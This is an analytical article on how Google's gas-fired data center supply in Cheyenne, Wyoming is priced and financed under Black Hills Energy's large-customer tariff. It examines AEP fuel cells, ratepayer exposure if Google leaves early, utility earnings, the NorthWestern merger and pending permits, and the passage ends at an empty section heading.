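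The fuel cells will probably run day and night, while the turbines follow changes in load. Under the take-or-pay contract, leaving the fuel cells idle saves Google little more than fuel, and stopping and restarting them strains the ceramic as it cools and reheats. If the fuel cells ran without interruption, they would produce 6.1 TWh a year, 39% of what the data center would use at full load.

### Why Google might pay $5,700 per kilowatt

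AEP's price is nearly twice the $3,050 per kilowatt that the Black Hills budget implies. For 702 MW, the difference is almost $1.9 billion. AEP has to recover its costs through the contract, so Google will eventually pay most of this. Assuming an 8% return over 20 years and a plant that runs 95% of the time, construction alone would cost Google about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. For gas plants built at the Black Hills price and used as heavily, construction would cost less than 4 cents.

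The best explanation is that fuel cells can be running sooner than turbines. Google seems to have customers waiting, since its cloud revenue grew 103% in the third quarter of 2026, Ehsan reports. Suppose the fuel cells let Google use 702 MW of computing one year earlier than turbines would. To recover the whole price difference in that year, Google would need to earn an extra 30 cents for each kilowatt-hour the data center used. An AI chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts with its cooling and rents for $2 an hour (both assumptions) brings in about $1.33 per kilowatt-hour. Most of that has to pay for the chip, but less than a quarter of it would cover the difference. If the wait for turbines were two or three years, the fuel cells would clearly be worth the higher price.

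AEP's other purchases support this explanation. Patel reports that it had secured about 13 GW of gas turbines by July, but for projects stretching through 2031. The week it announced the Cheyenne plant, AEP agreed to buy up to 1.6 GW of linear generators from Mainspring. These machines make electricity by moving magnets back and forth through copper coils, and they come from a different factory than turbines. If AEP could get all the turbines it wanted by 2028, it would have less reason to buy two kinds of less familiar equipment.

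Fuel cells are not especially quick to bring into service, however. AEP ordered them in January 2026 and expects full service almost three years later. Black Hills reserved its generating equipment in April and in June was aiming to start service in early 2028, though it could begin with power bought on the market. The fuel cells may therefore not arrive in Cheyenne before the first turbines, but they give Google 702 MW in 2027 and 2028 on top of the turbines that Black Hills and Tallgrass can get. If those two companies could have obtained another 700 MW of turbines by the end of 2028, Google is paying nearly $2 billion more than it needed to, unless easier carbon capture is worth that much to it.

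## How Wyoming's large-customer tariff divides the costs

AEP sells its fuel cell power to Google under a private contract, but Black Hills is a regulated monopoly and must charge Google under a rate schedule filed with Wyoming's utility regulator. In June 2026, Black Hills Corp. wrote that it expected to serve the project under its Large Power Contract Service (LPCS) tariff. LPCS almost certainly applies, although the headline terms of the October agreements don't mention a tariff.

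Cheyenne Light offers two tariffs for very large computing loads, according to Schlachter's slides: LPCS and an interruptible service for blockchain companies. The utility can cut off interruptible customers when supply is short, and Google could hardly run a data center that way. The details of the deal also fit LPCS. Customers on this tariff pay a "microgrid management fee", and Black Hills will manage most of Google's supply as a microgrid. They must also arrange capacity equal to at least 115% of their peak load. For a load of 1.8 GW, that is 2.07 GW, which nearly matches the 2.1 GW of contracted resources that Williams reported and is further evidence that the load is 1.8 GW.

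### Who qualifies and how the contract is made

The current text of the tariff is Black Hills Energy's *Large Power Contract Service* (2025). The tariff is open to customers who already buy power at one of the utility's two ordinary industrial rates and need at least 5 MW more. Those rates have a minimum of 13 MW, so a new customer needs about 18 MW in all, although the company's public leaflet, *Powering the Future*, gives the threshold as 13 MW. Google's load is about a hundred times either figure.

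Google therefore has to keep buying at least 13 MW at an ordinary industrial rate, and Black Hills can require more. For that part of its load, Google pays the rate the regulator sets in a general rate case, as a local factory would. Several of the LPCS charges are also based on numbers set in the last rate case, such as the allowed return on equity. This probably explains why Google petitioned to join a rate case in August, before it had signed a contract.

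A customer must also meet at least one of three conditions: it accepts non-standard service, it has unique requirements, or it has a realistic alternative to buying from Cheyenne Light. The alternative can be another energy source or another place to build. Google could have built its campus in a different state, which gave it bargaining power that a household in Cheyenne doesn't have.

The customer applies in writing, and either side can decline to negotiate. If they agree, they sign a confidential contract, which the utility files under seal with the Public Service Commission before it sends the first bill. The tariff requires only this filing and does not mention separate approval of the contract. Wes Ashton, a Black Hills vice president, described a stricter process to Jean, in which regulators review the plan for serving each large customer and judge whether it protects existing ratepayers.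 Both accounts can be true, because the commission also has to approve major new facilities and can ask about the contract then, though the tariff alone does not guarantee that review.

Under an extra restriction, existing industrial customers can move load to LPCS only to the extent that the peak demand of ordinary customers has grown beyond 215 MW, the level used to set the current base rates. Without this rule, a factory could leave the ordinary rate and stop paying its share of plants that the utility had built partly for it, leaving the remaining customers to cover the difference. The restriction barely affects Google, which is bringing new load. But the 215 MW figure also indicates the size of the customer base that would share a loss. It is only about half of the 439 MW record peak that Howland reported for the whole system, and much of the rest is probably data centers with their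 own contracts.

### How the utility obtains the power

LPCS customers have to provide their own capacity but don't have to own it. They can use their own generators, plants that Cheyenne Light builds for one or several LPCS customers, renewable plants, batteries, or purchase contracts of at least a year tied to real plants. Shorter contracts can fill temporary gaps. Black Hills' new gas plants, Tallgrass's turbines and AEP's fuel cells could all count.

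The utility charges the customer the actual cost of the capacity and energy it buys or generates for the customer, including transmission and the services that keep the grid stable. If the customer has too little capacity, the utility can buy more at the customer's expense or reduce the customer's service. If the customer has too much, the utility can sell the surplus on the customer's behalf and bill the customer for the cost of the sale.

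A separate rule covers power that Cheyenne Light buys on the market for several groups of customers at once. Suppose it buys 50 MW for households and 300 MW for Google for the same hour, some at $40 per megawatt-hour from one seller and the rest at $70 from another. The households get the $40 power first. The rule applies only to similar purchases made at the same time for the same delivery period. If Cheyenne Light bought Google's supply cheaply a year ahead and prices then jumped, households would still pay the higher price for power bought on the day.

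### Where each dollar goes

The tariff assigns costs to each LPCS customer individually and keeps these customers out of the studies that divide costs among households, shops and factories. This approach, which the industry calls ring-fencing, works better for some costs than for others, especially after the customer leaves.

| One dollar spent on | Who pays while Google is a customer | Who is exposed if Google leaves |
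|---|---|---|
| New plant for Google | Google | Google up to its exit terms, then shareholders or other customers |
| Fuel for Google's power | Google | Nobody, since an idle plant burns no fuel |
| Google's substation | Google | Almost nobody, if Google has paid in advance |
| Shared transmission lines | Google and other customers, by share of load | Other customers |
| Administration | Google, at a negotiated rate | Shareholders at first, other customers after the next rate case |

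While the contract is in force, Google pays for any plant that Black Hills builds for it, even if the plant stands idle, because the tariff charges for capacity separately from energy. Google's November pledge to pay for all the power it uses did not cover unused capacity. Under the tariff, if Google filled only half of its buildings, it would still owe the cost of the plants built to supply all of them.

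Ordinary customers pay for changes in fuel and power costs through the power cost adjustment on their bills. The adjustment does not cover LPCS customers. If the price of gas doubles, Google's energy charge rises, and none of the added cost of Google's fuel goes into ordinary customers' adjustment.

LPCS customers pay directly for the substations that serve them and for any distribution and transmission upgrades needed to reach their sites, according to *Data Center Briefing*, a presentation to Wyoming legislators (Bush, 2024). Google's $20.5 million substation is one such cost. When a customer pays for equipment up front, others have little left to cover if that customer leaves.

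Large transmission lines serve everyone, so the utility can't assign their cost to one customer. Google instead pays a share equal to its share of the load, which is the best argument that a data center can lower other customers' bills. If the shared network costs $100 and Google's grid service adds 590 MW to a system where all other customers together use 439 MW, Google pays 590 ÷ 1,029 of the cost, or 57%, and the others pay $43 instead of $100. The cost of the network could rise to about $234 before the others paid more than they did without Google.

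How the costs are divided depends on how the utility measures each customer's load. Utilities often use each customer's demand in the hour when the whole system's demand peaks. If Google's microgrid supplies nearly all its power in that hour, Google's measured share could be very small, even though the network must be able to deliver 590 MW when the microgrid has a problem. A contract that charges Google for the capacity it reserves on the network would avoid this.

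**Administration.** The tariff includes a sample calculation for overhead such as office staff and billing. It takes the $2.99 million of overhead assigned to ordinary industrial customers, subtracts about $480,000 that LPCS customers already contribute, and divides the rest by those industrial customers' demand. The result is $3.68 per kilowatt of peak demand per month. At that rate, a customer with a 1.8 GW load would pay $79 million a year, more than 26 times the overhead in the calculation. Google surely negotiated a much lower rate, which the tariff allows. Even 50 cents per kilowatt would bring in nearly $11 million a year, which would cover a substantial part of the utility's overhead if the regulator credited it to other customers.

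The microgrid management fee compensates Black Hills for the profit it would have made by serving the customer at ordinary rates, so the money goes to shareholders. In the tariff's example, which assumes a plant costing $56.7 million, the fee is $8.16 per kilowatt per month in the first year and averages $6.01 over 15 years. Google's fee is also subject to negotiation.

### What would be left to pay if Google left

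The following example is illustrative. It uses Black Hills' planned $1.8 billion investment in gas-fired generation, which Pattanaik reported, and assumes that Google pays the plants off in equal yearly amounts. If *C* is the original cost, *N* the number of years over which Google pays it off, and *t* the number of years that have passed, the unrecovered cost is:

unrecovered cost = C × (1 − t/N)

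| Payoff period | Yearly payment | Left after 8 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $90 million | $1.08 billion | $0 |
| 30 years | $60 million | $1.32 billion | $600 million |

With a 20-year payoff, if Google left early, after eight years, it would have paid $720 million and would leave $1.08 billion unpaid. With a 30-year payoff, Google could complete a 20-year contract, owe nothing further under it, and still leave $600 million unpaid. A longer payoff lowers Google's annual payments but leaves more risk with someone else.

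The example leaves out the return on the investment, taxes, the cost of removing a plant, and resale. If Black Hills could sell the plants after eight years for half of their remaining value, it would lose $540 million instead of $1.08 billion. It might get more than half if turbines were as scarce as in 2026. But Google would be most likely to leave when demand for computing had collapsed, and other companies would probably want less power then too.

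In the worst case, there would be no exit fee and no buyer, and the regulator would let Black Hills collect the whole $1.08 billion from ordinary customers over the 12 years left on the schedule, or $90 million a year. If those customers' demand still peaks at 215 MW and averages 65% of that, they use about 1,200 GWh a year. The charge would be more than 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $50 a month for a household that uses 700 kilowatt-hours a month. A return on the unpaid balance would increase the charge.

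That outcome is unlikely. A regulator would be under great pressure not to raise bills that much for plants that ordinary customers never asked for, and ring-fencing gives it a good reason to refuse. Black Hills would need permission to move the plants into general rates, and its shareholders would bear the loss until then. Those shareholders have owned a larger company, with 2.2 million customers, since the merger closed in November, according to secwatch.observer's *Black Hills–NorthWestern all-stock merger closes* (2026).

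A more realistic risk is that some of the costs would shift to ordinary customers. Cheyenne Light's other business is growing quickly, and if Google left, the utility could propose to the regulator that its other customers take on some of the plants for less than the price of new ones. An outsider would find it difficult to tell whether those customers were getting a fair deal on capacity they needed or paying for more than they needed because the utility was eager to recover its money.

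The $1.8 billion may also understate the amount at stake, because it leaves out the power that Black Hills will buy from Tallgrass. If Black Hills had promised to pay Tallgrass for 20 years while Google could leave after eight, Black Hills would owe money for power it could not use. The tariff charges the customer for such purchases, but this works only if the customer stays or its contract makes it pay on leaving. Either the Tallgrass contract should end whenever Google's does, or Google should guarantee the Tallgrass contract.

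### The contract terms that decide who pays

Under the tariff, an LPCS customer can end its service with 10 days' notice, as long as it fulfills its obligations under the contract. Moving to one of the utility's ordinary rates requires four years' notice. The longer period gives the utility time to study the grid and add capacity, which protects other customers from a sudden 1.8 GW demand on the regulated system. If Google ended its service instead, almost all of the protection for other customers would have to come from the confidential contract.

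An exit fee is the most direct form. If Google left after eight years and had to pay the plants' unrecovered cost, it would owe $1.08 billion on the 20-year schedule, and neither shareholders nor other customers would lose anything on the plants. A fixed fee of $300 million would leave $780 million unrecovered. A fee equal to the unrecovered cost is fairer to both sides than a fixed amount, because it falls as Google pays off the plants.

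Minimum payments can serve much the same purpose if they continue after a customer gives notice that it is leaving. If the contract required Google to keep paying its yearly $90 million for four years after giving notice, Black Hills would receive another $360 million and have four years to look for a new customer. $720 million would remain. AEP's take-or-pay contract with Google is a strong version of this because the payments last for 20 years.

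The tariff lets Black Hills ask a large customer for collateral but doesn't require it to. The collateral can be a deposit, a performance guarantee or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't. Google owns the data center through a subsidiary. If that subsidiary is also responsible for the power bill and has few other assets, Black Hills may be unable to collect much of a large exit fee unless Alphabet or Google guarantees it. A guarantee would cost Alphabet very little, so it would be surprising if Black Hills hadn't asked for one.

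The payoff period matters just as much, because the utility will own the plants outright in 2049 only if Google has paid them off by then.

### How well the tariff protects other customers

When Related Digital broke ground on its campus in 2025, Black Hills' chief executive, Linn Evans, said the tariff had "no cost impact" on other customers. The company makes the same promise to residents in its leaflet. Jean's report quotes Ashton as saying that "the cost-causer is the cost-payer". He also argued that data centers help other customers by paying for grid improvements, and that rates have held steady as a result, but he had no figure for the size of that benefit.

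The company's record is fairly good. By June 2026 it was serving about 12 data center sites for roughly eight customers, and it had asked for only one increase in base rates in a decade. Its electric system in Cheyenne has ranked in the top quarter of the industry for reliability for ten years. Jean reports that regulators, legislators and consumer advocates in Wyoming have all praised the tariff. At least some of these groups would probably have complained if data centers had been pushing large costs onto households.

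But the record offers little evidence about a customer like Google. For most of that time Black Hills bought power on the market for its data centers, so there was hardly any plant to strand. As Jean also notes, none of the large customers has left or cut back yet. Base rates are also only part of the bill. In November 2025 the Wyoming Public Service Commission gave notice that Cheyenne Light had applied for a separate transmission charge of 3.575 cents per kilowatt-hour for households, or about $25 a month for a household using 700 kilowatt-hours. If data centers had raised this charge, a count of base-rate requests would not show it, though the charge alone is not evidence that they did.

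The company's claim is hard to check because the contract is confidential. The commission can read it, but the public cannot and has to trust that the commission looked closely at the exit terms. Ring-fencing is meant to protect other customers, but it also makes the claim harder to check. Outsiders usually look for unfair cost-sharing in the studies that a utility files in a rate case, and those studies do not include LPCS customers as a group. Google has good reasons to keep its power price from competitors, but less reason to hide the minimum payment period, the exit formula and the name of the guarantor. Black Hills could publish those terms without revealing the price.

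#### Shared transmission

Consumer advocates elsewhere have raised problems that could also arise in Cheyenne. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026), an article about Google's deal with the utility AES Indiana, reports an expert's view that it is fairly easy to trace a local grid upgrade to one data center but much harder to decide who should pay for regional upgrades, especially when they cross state lines. Wyoming's tariff deals well with local upgrades. But if several data centers together make a new regional line necessary, no single one of them caused it, and its cost becomes part of the shared network's costs.

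Google's departure would then raise everyone else's share. In the earlier example, suppose the cost of the network doubled to $200 while Google was a customer. The other customers would pay about $85, less than the $100 they paid before. If Google left, they would pay the whole $200. This is probably the most likely way for Google's project to raise household bills, and an exit fee that covered only the power plants would not prevent it.

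#### Gas and market prices

The tariff separates Google's fuel bill from other customers' bills, but Google's demand can still affect the price of fuel. At the 13,400 GWh a year estimated earlier, and assuming 8,000 British thermal units of gas per kilowatt-hour, the campus would need about 0.3 billion cubic feet of gas a day. That is roughly 0.3% of American consumption, too little to move the national price much. The effect could be larger on a cold day when the region's pipelines are full and households need gas for heating. Google's demand could also raise electricity prices whenever its grid service depends on market purchases. Households would still get the cheapest power that Cheyenne Light bought, but even that power might cost more than it would have without Google's demand.

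#### Reserves

The tariff counts generators at their nameplate capacity, with no deduction for Cheyenne's thin air or for breakdowns, so the usable margin can be smaller than the required 15%. A 1.8 GW load requires 2.07 GW of capacity, but if turbines with that capacity lost a fifth of their output to altitude, they would deliver only 1.66 GW. Google's 2.7 GW portfolio is well above the minimum, so it shouldn't have this problem if all of it gets built.

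The capacity requirement also follows the customer's actual monthly peak. In a month when Google's load peaked at 500 MW, it would need only 575 MW of capacity. This suits a campus that is still growing, but it means the 115% rule does not oblige Google to pay for the plants it will need in 2030. If Google had too little capacity in some month, the utility could cut back its service, which protects other customers if the utility can do so quickly enough. A sudden failure of the microgrid could put as much as 590 MW on the ordinary grid, so other customers' protection depends on the switches and control systems as well as the contract.

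#### Whether the ring fence covers Black Hills' own plants

It is unclear which rate applies to the 590 MW of grid service. If LPCS applies, Google is responsible for the plants that provide the service, as described above. But Black Hills can require a large customer to take more than the minimum at an ordinary industrial rate. If it did so for the whole 590 MW, the new plants could become part of the common system, and the regulator would divide their cost among all customers. Households would then share some of the risk from the start, even without a bailout.

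The first arrangement is much more likely. In June, Black Hills Corp. said it expected LPCS to cover the project and did not exclude any part of it, and the customer was already paying for the generating equipment in advance. But the commission should confirm this, because the ring fence is of little use if the $1.8 billion falls outside it.

West Virginia regulators approved a $2.5 billion gas plant despite objections from consumer advocates and environmental groups, according to Utility Dive's *West Virginia greenlights $2.5B gas plant* (2026). The opponents argued that the utilities' growth forecasts were doubtful and that the project shifted risk to ratepayers. The objection about forecasts is weaker in Cheyenne, where Black Hills has a signed contract with a very rich customer, but the strength of the objection about risk depends on the contract's exit terms.

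The tariff protects other customers well while Google is paying its bills, and the shared network might even become cheaper for them. The effect on them is much less certain if Google leaves early. The claim of "no cost impact" is therefore too strong as a promise about the next 20 years, though it may well turn out to be true.

### Google's agreement with Xcel in Minnesota

Google made a similar promise in February 2026, when it announced a data center in Pine Island, Minnesota, where Xcel Energy is the local utility. Kobor (2026) writes in *Google is coming to Minnesota and advancing clean energy goals* that Google will "pay all costs associated with our electric service". This is broader than the Wyoming pledge as Ehsan reported it, since the cost of electric service can include power lines and reserve plants as well as the power Google uses. Neither pledge specifies what Google would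 owe after leaving.

The Minnesota agreement adds 1,400 MW of wind, 200 MW of solar and 300 MW of iron-air batteries to Xcel's grid, whereas Cheyenne's microgrid is gas-fired. Google will pay for clean energy through a special contract charge, which it modeled on an earlier arrangement with the Nevada utility NV Energy. It will also give $50 million to a program that installs small batteries around Xcel's system.

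| | Cheyenne | Pine Island |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Cheyenne Light | Xcel Energy |
| Announced resources | About 2.7 GW, mainly gas | 1.9 GW of wind, solar and batteries |
| Connection | Mostly a private microgrid | Xcel's shared grid |
| Google's pledge | To pay for all power used | To pay all costs of its electric service |
| Fuel price risk | On Google under the LPCS tariff | None for the wind and solar plants |

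Nearly all the cost of a wind farm comes at the start, so Minnesota could also be left with a large unpaid balance if the data center left early. But Xcel could use the wind farms to serve its other customers and save fuel at its existing plants. Cheyenne Light's own system is too small to use much of the 2.1 GW of gas-fired capacity, so it would have to sell the power to other utilities, if the transmission lines could carry it, or find another data center.

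A private microgrid benefits ratepayers by making it easier to see which plants belong to Google. On a shared grid, the utility and its regulator have to work out how much of the new plants' cost Google caused and how much other customers benefit from them. Wyoming's arrangement therefore makes it easier to charge Google for the plants, although they are harder to reuse than under Minnesota's. For a utility as small as Cheyenne Light, separate accounts are probably the better choice, but only if the contract makes Google pay when it leaves.

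## What Black Hills invests and how it earns on it

Black Hills' shareholders will probably earn most of their profit from the Google deal on the $1.8 billion of gas plants, which also expose them to a loss if Google leaves. A utility can profit from a data center by buying power for it and charging a fee, or by building plants and earning a return on them. Until now Black Hills has mostly bought power for the data centers it serves in Cheyenne, but the Google deal moves it toward owning plants.

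### Buying power for a fee

Suppose a data center uses 100 MW and pays the utility a fee of $1 per kilowatt per month on top of the cost of its power. The utility collects $1.2 million a year and needs almost no capital, because the customer pays for the electricity. To make the same profit by owning a plant, the utility would need to invest about $19 million, assuming that shareholders put up half and earn 10% on their half after tax. The fee is therefore very profitable for the capital it requires, but the total profit is small.

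Black Hills Corp. (2024) promoted this approach as an "innovative service model" when it announced its agreement with Meta in July 2024. The LPCS tariff already allowed the company to build plants for such customers, but the company had little reason to while it could buy enough power on the market.

### The return on $1.8 billion

A utility pays for a plant partly with borrowed money and partly with shareholders' money, which is called equity. Lenders receive interest, and shareholders earn a profit only on their part:

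annual equity earnings = investment × equity share × allowed return on equity

If half of the $1.8 billion is equity and the return is 10%, shareholders earn $90 million in the first full year. This is an illustration. The investment is the company's figure, while the equity share and the return are assumptions typical of American utilities. The result doesn't change much within the usual range:

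| Equity share | 9% return | 10% return | 11% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | $73 million | $81 million | $89 million |
| 50% | $81 million | $90 million | $99 million |
| 55% | $89 million | $99 million | $109 million |

Google would pay roughly $250 million in the first year, before fuel, wages and repairs. On top of the $90 million, depreciation over 20 years adds another $90 million, interest at an assumed 5.5% adds about $50 million, and federal income tax adds about $24 million.

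The annual profit shrinks as Google pays off the plants. On a 20-year schedule, it falls by $4.5 million a year and totals $945 million. On a 30-year schedule, it falls more slowly, and shareholders earn about $1.23 billion in the first 20 years. This gives them a reason to prefer the 30-year schedule, even though it leaves $600 million to recover after Google's contract ends.

Google's cash advances could reduce these figures, because a utility normally earns no return on equipment that a customer has paid for. The July ceiling on the advances was $377 million. If Google left that much in the project permanently, Black Hills would have about $1.42 billion of its own money invested and would earn $71 million in the first year. But the advances were refundable, so Black Hills will more likely return them or credit them against Google's bills, and then finance the whole $1.8 billion itself.

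### A contract return built from regulated numbers

An ordinary power plant earns a return that the Wyoming Public Service Commission can change in each rate case. The plants serving Google will most likely earn a return set by contract instead, but that return still depends on rate cases, because the LPCS tariff uses the return on equity from the most recent one.

The commission keeps more influence over the return if the contract updates it after each rate case than if the contract fixes it for its whole length. With updates, a cut from 10% to 9.5% would cost shareholders $4.5 million in the first year. A fixed return would protect them from such cuts, but they would also miss any increase if interest rates rose.

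Black Hills would earn a fully regulated return only if it served the 590 MW of grid power at an ordinary industrial rate. Shareholders might not mind that, because once a regulator has accepted a plant into the common rate base, it usually lets the utility keep recovering the plant's cost after a customer leaves.

### How far the deal shifts the company's earnings

Black Hills will also earn a fee for managing Google's microgrid. On a load of 1.8 GW, each $1 per kilowatt per month would bring in $21.6 million a year, or about $17 million after federal tax (Wyoming has no corporate income tax). A fee of about $5.30 would match the $90 million from the plants.

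That is possible, because the sample fee in the tariff averages $6.01. But the sample is for a much smaller customer, and Google almost certainly negotiated a discount. If the fee is $1 or $2, the plants would earn roughly three to five times as much as the fee brings in.

The deal's headline terms include no earnings forecast, but its effect on profit can be roughly estimated. In early October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Black Hills (BKH) Stock Price, News & Analysis* listed yearly revenue of $2.3 billion and a profit margin of 13%, or about $300 million in profit. Cheyenne Light's record peak is 224 MW above the 215 MW that the tariff uses for ordinary customers. If data centers paying the sample fee accounted for all 224 MW, they would contribute about $13 million after tax, or 4% of the company's profit. Another $90 million from Google's plants would raise the data centers' share to about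 26% of the larger total.

The 4% is the less reliable of these two numbers because the existing customers also negotiated their own fees. But even if it were 8%, the plants for one customer would earn several times as much as the entire data center business Black Hills had built over more than ten years.

### Raising the money

Black Hills had a $1 billion capital plan for 2025, according to Linn Evans, then its chief executive, in Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* for the third quarter of that year. Google's plants therefore cost almost as much as two years of the company's normal investment. The timing helps a little, because two large projects are due to end as the spending for Google picks up. In its results for the same quarter, Black Hills Corp. expected to finish a 260-mile transmission line in Wyoming by the end of 2025 and the Lange II gas plant in the second half of 2026.

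If the company finances half the cost of the plants with debt, it needs $900 million of equity. Little of this can come from retained profits. At the 3.64% dividend yield listed by 24/7 Wall St., the company pays out about $210 million of its $300 million annual profit, and the remaining $90 million also has to support all its other projects. It will probably sell new shares. At the early October price of about $76.50, raising the full $900 million would take almost 12 million new shares, on top of the roughly 76 million that existed then.

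New shares reduce each share's portion of the profit. Without the merger, $90 million of additional profit and 12 million additional shares would have raised earnings per share by about 50 cents, or 12%. The company might also have to sell the shares before the plants start running. Utilities can usually record an allowance for the cost of financing construction, which supports reported profits while they build, but they don't receive the cash until customers start paying for the plant.

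Google's plants start in 2028 and can add little to profits in 2026, but the company's 2026 earnings guidance helps show how large the expected 50 cents per share is. On 5 August, two months before the deal was announced, the guidance was $4.25 to $4.45 per share, and analysts expected $4.33 on average, according to Hupp (2026), in *Black Hills (NYSE:BKH) Updates FY 2026 Earnings Guidance*. The midpoint of the guidance was 25 cents higher than the midpoint for 2025, so the plants would add about as much per share as two years of ordinary growth.

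#### Debt and credit ratings

Rating agencies judge how safe a company's debt is, and a lower rating makes borrowing more expensive. One of their main tests for utilities compares a year's cash flow with total debt. In their first full year, the plants for Google would produce about $180 million of cash (profit plus depreciation) against $900 million of debt. That is a ratio of 20%, compared with the mid-teens for many American utilities. The plants would help the company's credit once they were running, but during construction they add debt and no cash, which lowers the ratio.

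Some credit rating agencies treat part of a utility's long-term commitment to buy power as debt, since the utility has to pay the seller whatever happens. Tallgrass's turbines may cost $2.8 billion to $4.2 billion by the earlier estimate, more than Black Hills is spending on its own plants, and Tallgrass will want to recover that through its sales to Black Hills. An agency would worry much less about this commitment if Google's contract clearly required Google to cover the payments. The exit terms therefore affect what Black Hills pays to borrow even if Google never uses them.

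### What investors made of it

Investorideas Newswire listed Black Hills among the New York Stock Exchange's top gainers on 7 October. In early October the company's market value was $5.8 billion, or 19.3 times its yearly profit. At that multiple, the likely additional profit of $90 million a year would be worth about $1.7 billion. Shareholders would have to put in $900 million to get it, so they would gain about $840 million, and a reasonable rise in the company's value would have been about 14%.

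This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, at least for the plants alone. The profits are more than a year away, and investors had known for months that Black Hills was negotiating with a hyperscaler over a 1.8 GW data center. The signed contracts mostly removed the risk that the talks would fail, so a rise of several percent would have made sense. A rise much above 14% would have meant that investors expected a large management fee or more deals of the same kind.

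The calculation also shows why utility investors like construction. They were paying $19.30 for each dollar of yearly profit, but at a 10% return, shareholders need to invest only $10 in a new plant to earn a dollar a year. As long as that gap lasts, a utility can raise its share price by building almost anything that a regulator or a customer will pay for, so outsiders have good reason to check whether Google needs all of the plants.

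### Depending on one very large customer

Google's credit is among the best of any electricity customer, and most developers asking utilities for gigawatts of power have far worse credit. If Crusoe had signed the contract, Black Hills would have had to consider whether its customer would still be in business in 2040.

Google's good credit helps Black Hills only to the extent that the contract obliges Google to pay. As a simplified example, suppose there is a 5% chance that Google leaves after eight years and Black Hills loses $540 million, as in the earlier example where it resells the plants for half of their remaining value. The average loss is $27 million, which is small beside $945 million of expected profit. But if Google did leave, the $540 million loss would equal almost two years of Black Hills' profit from before the merger.

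The average loss would be the same with ten customers a tenth of Google's size, each with a 5% chance of leaving. There would be a 40% chance that at least one left, but a single departure would cost only $54 million, and losing all ten would be practically impossible if they decided independently.

The customers that could replace Google in Cheyenne are nearly all in the same business, so a slump in demand for AI computing would hit them together. The Microsoft deals that Howland reported in November therefore diversify Black Hills' business less than they seem to. They protect it if Google loses market share to Microsoft or moves its computing elsewhere, but not if both companies have built too many data centers.

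One customer like Google is probably safer for shareholders than several thinly financed ones, provided that Alphabet guarantees the payments and Google has to pay off the plants when it leaves.

### The merger with NorthWestern Energy

Black Hills' merger with NorthWestern, a utility group also based in South Dakota, has made the company larger and therefore less dependent on Google. The two companies announced the merger on 19 August 2025, more than a year before the Google agreements. S&P Global (2025) reported that their executives argued they needed scale and growth.

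Press accounts give very different sizes for Black Hills' merger with NorthWestern because they measure different things. The most common figure, $15.4 billion, is the value of both companies including their debt, of which about $7.8 billion was equity. Bloomberg's *Black Hills to Merge With NorthWestern in $3.6 Billion Deal* (2025) counts only what Black Hills was paying for NorthWestern's shares.

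Black Hills paid in its own stock, giving NorthWestern's shareholders 0.98 of a share for each one they owned, or about 60.2 million new shares, according to secwatch.observer. That gave them roughly 44% of the combined company. Because the agreement fixed the number of shares and not their dollar value, NorthWestern's owners gained when Black Hills' stock rose. At the early October price, the new shares were worth about $4.6 billion, a billion more than when the companies announced the merger.

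#### Approvals and closing

The companies applied for state approval in Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota, but not in Wyoming, where the Google plants will be. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the merger on 29 May 2026 in *Order Authorizing Merger and Disposition of Jurisdictional Facilities and Acquisition of Securities* (2026).

South Dakota approved the merger in June, with conditions that included longer rate freezes. A vice chair of the South Dakota Public Utilities Commission noted that shareholders, not customers, must cover the merger's costs and that the utilities must continue to file for rates separately. Separate filings make it harder to recover losses in Cheyenne from customers in another state.

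Montana was the last state to decide, and its commission approved the merger 3 to 2 on 10 November (MATR, *Montana’s Public Service Commission approved a $15.4 billion merger*, 2026). Its order states that rates will not rise as a direct result of the merger (KOTA, *Montana Regulators Approve NorthWestern-Black Hills Energy Merger*, 2026), which does not rule out indirect increases. Opponents worried about later increases and about the power that data centers would need. One commissioner, Randy Pinocci, wanted conditions that would have lowered rates (KSEN, *Montana PSC Approves $15.4-billion NorthWestern And Black Hills Merger*). The commission pointed out that it has no say over where data centers go.

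The merger closed within a week of that vote. The company, now named Bright Horizon Energy, reported the closing early on Monday, 16 November, and its shares began trading that day under the symbol HZN.

#### Who holds the Google obligations

The company that signed with Google still exists. Under the merger agreement, a temporary subsidiary of Black Hills merged into NorthWestern, making NorthWestern a subsidiary of Black Hills, according to a filing published by Boardroom Alpha. Black Hills remained the parent and changed its name to Bright Horizon, so it did not have to transfer its contracts. Any promise the parent made to Google still binds it, and Cheyenne Light, which serves Google under the tariff, remains one of its utilities.

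NorthWestern's former shareholders now own part of the project, though joining the group does not by itself make NorthWestern's utility owe Google anything. If NorthWestern earns about as much per new share as Black Hills did per old one, the group's yearly profit excluding Google is about $540 million. The plants would then provide 14% of total profit, compared with 23% for Black Hills alone, and would add about 30 cents to earnings per share instead of 50. A $540 million loss would equal about one year of the group's profit excluding Google, compared with almost two years for Black Hills alone.

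The merger also changed who manages the risk. NorthWestern's former chief executive, Brian Bird, now runs the company in place of Evans, who led the negotiations with Google. But Black Hills chose six of the eleven directors, so its appointees hold a narrow majority on the board that must oversee the construction.

Shareholders also agreed to triple the number of shares the company may issue, from 100 million to 300 million. The merger alone required an increase, because it brought the total to about 136 million. The new limit leaves room for another 164 million, and Black Hills would need to sell only about 12 million of those to pay for Google's plants.

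## Permits, land and grid connections needed before 2030

Before Google can draw power under the signed contracts, several companies must finish a substation, a gas pipeline and the power plants, and they need permission from county, state and federal agencies. The substation and the pipeline are the furthest along, since construction of both began in the first half of 2026.

| Requirement | Who decides or builds | Latest known status |
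|---|---|---|
| Zoning and site plans | Laramie County | Approved in October 2025 and January 2026; Google filed a revised plan in June |
| CPCN for the substation | Wyoming Public Service Commission | Approved in May 2026; construction began on 10 June |
| CPCN for Black Hills' gas plants | Wyoming Public Service Commission | No known application |
| Air permit for Tallgrass's site | State of Wyoming | Issued on 2 July; amendment pending in August |
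| Industrial siting permit | Wyoming Industrial Siting Council | Unclear |
| Waiver for Tallgrass's power lines | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Requested by 1 September; outcome unclear |
| Gas pipeline branch | Tallgrass | Under construction since 2 March |
| Two large gas turbines | Mitsubishi, for Tallgrass | First major parts due from July 2026 |

Most of these dates come from public filings that measuredai compiled in August, so the agencies may have settled some of the pending items since then.

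### How the site connects to the grid

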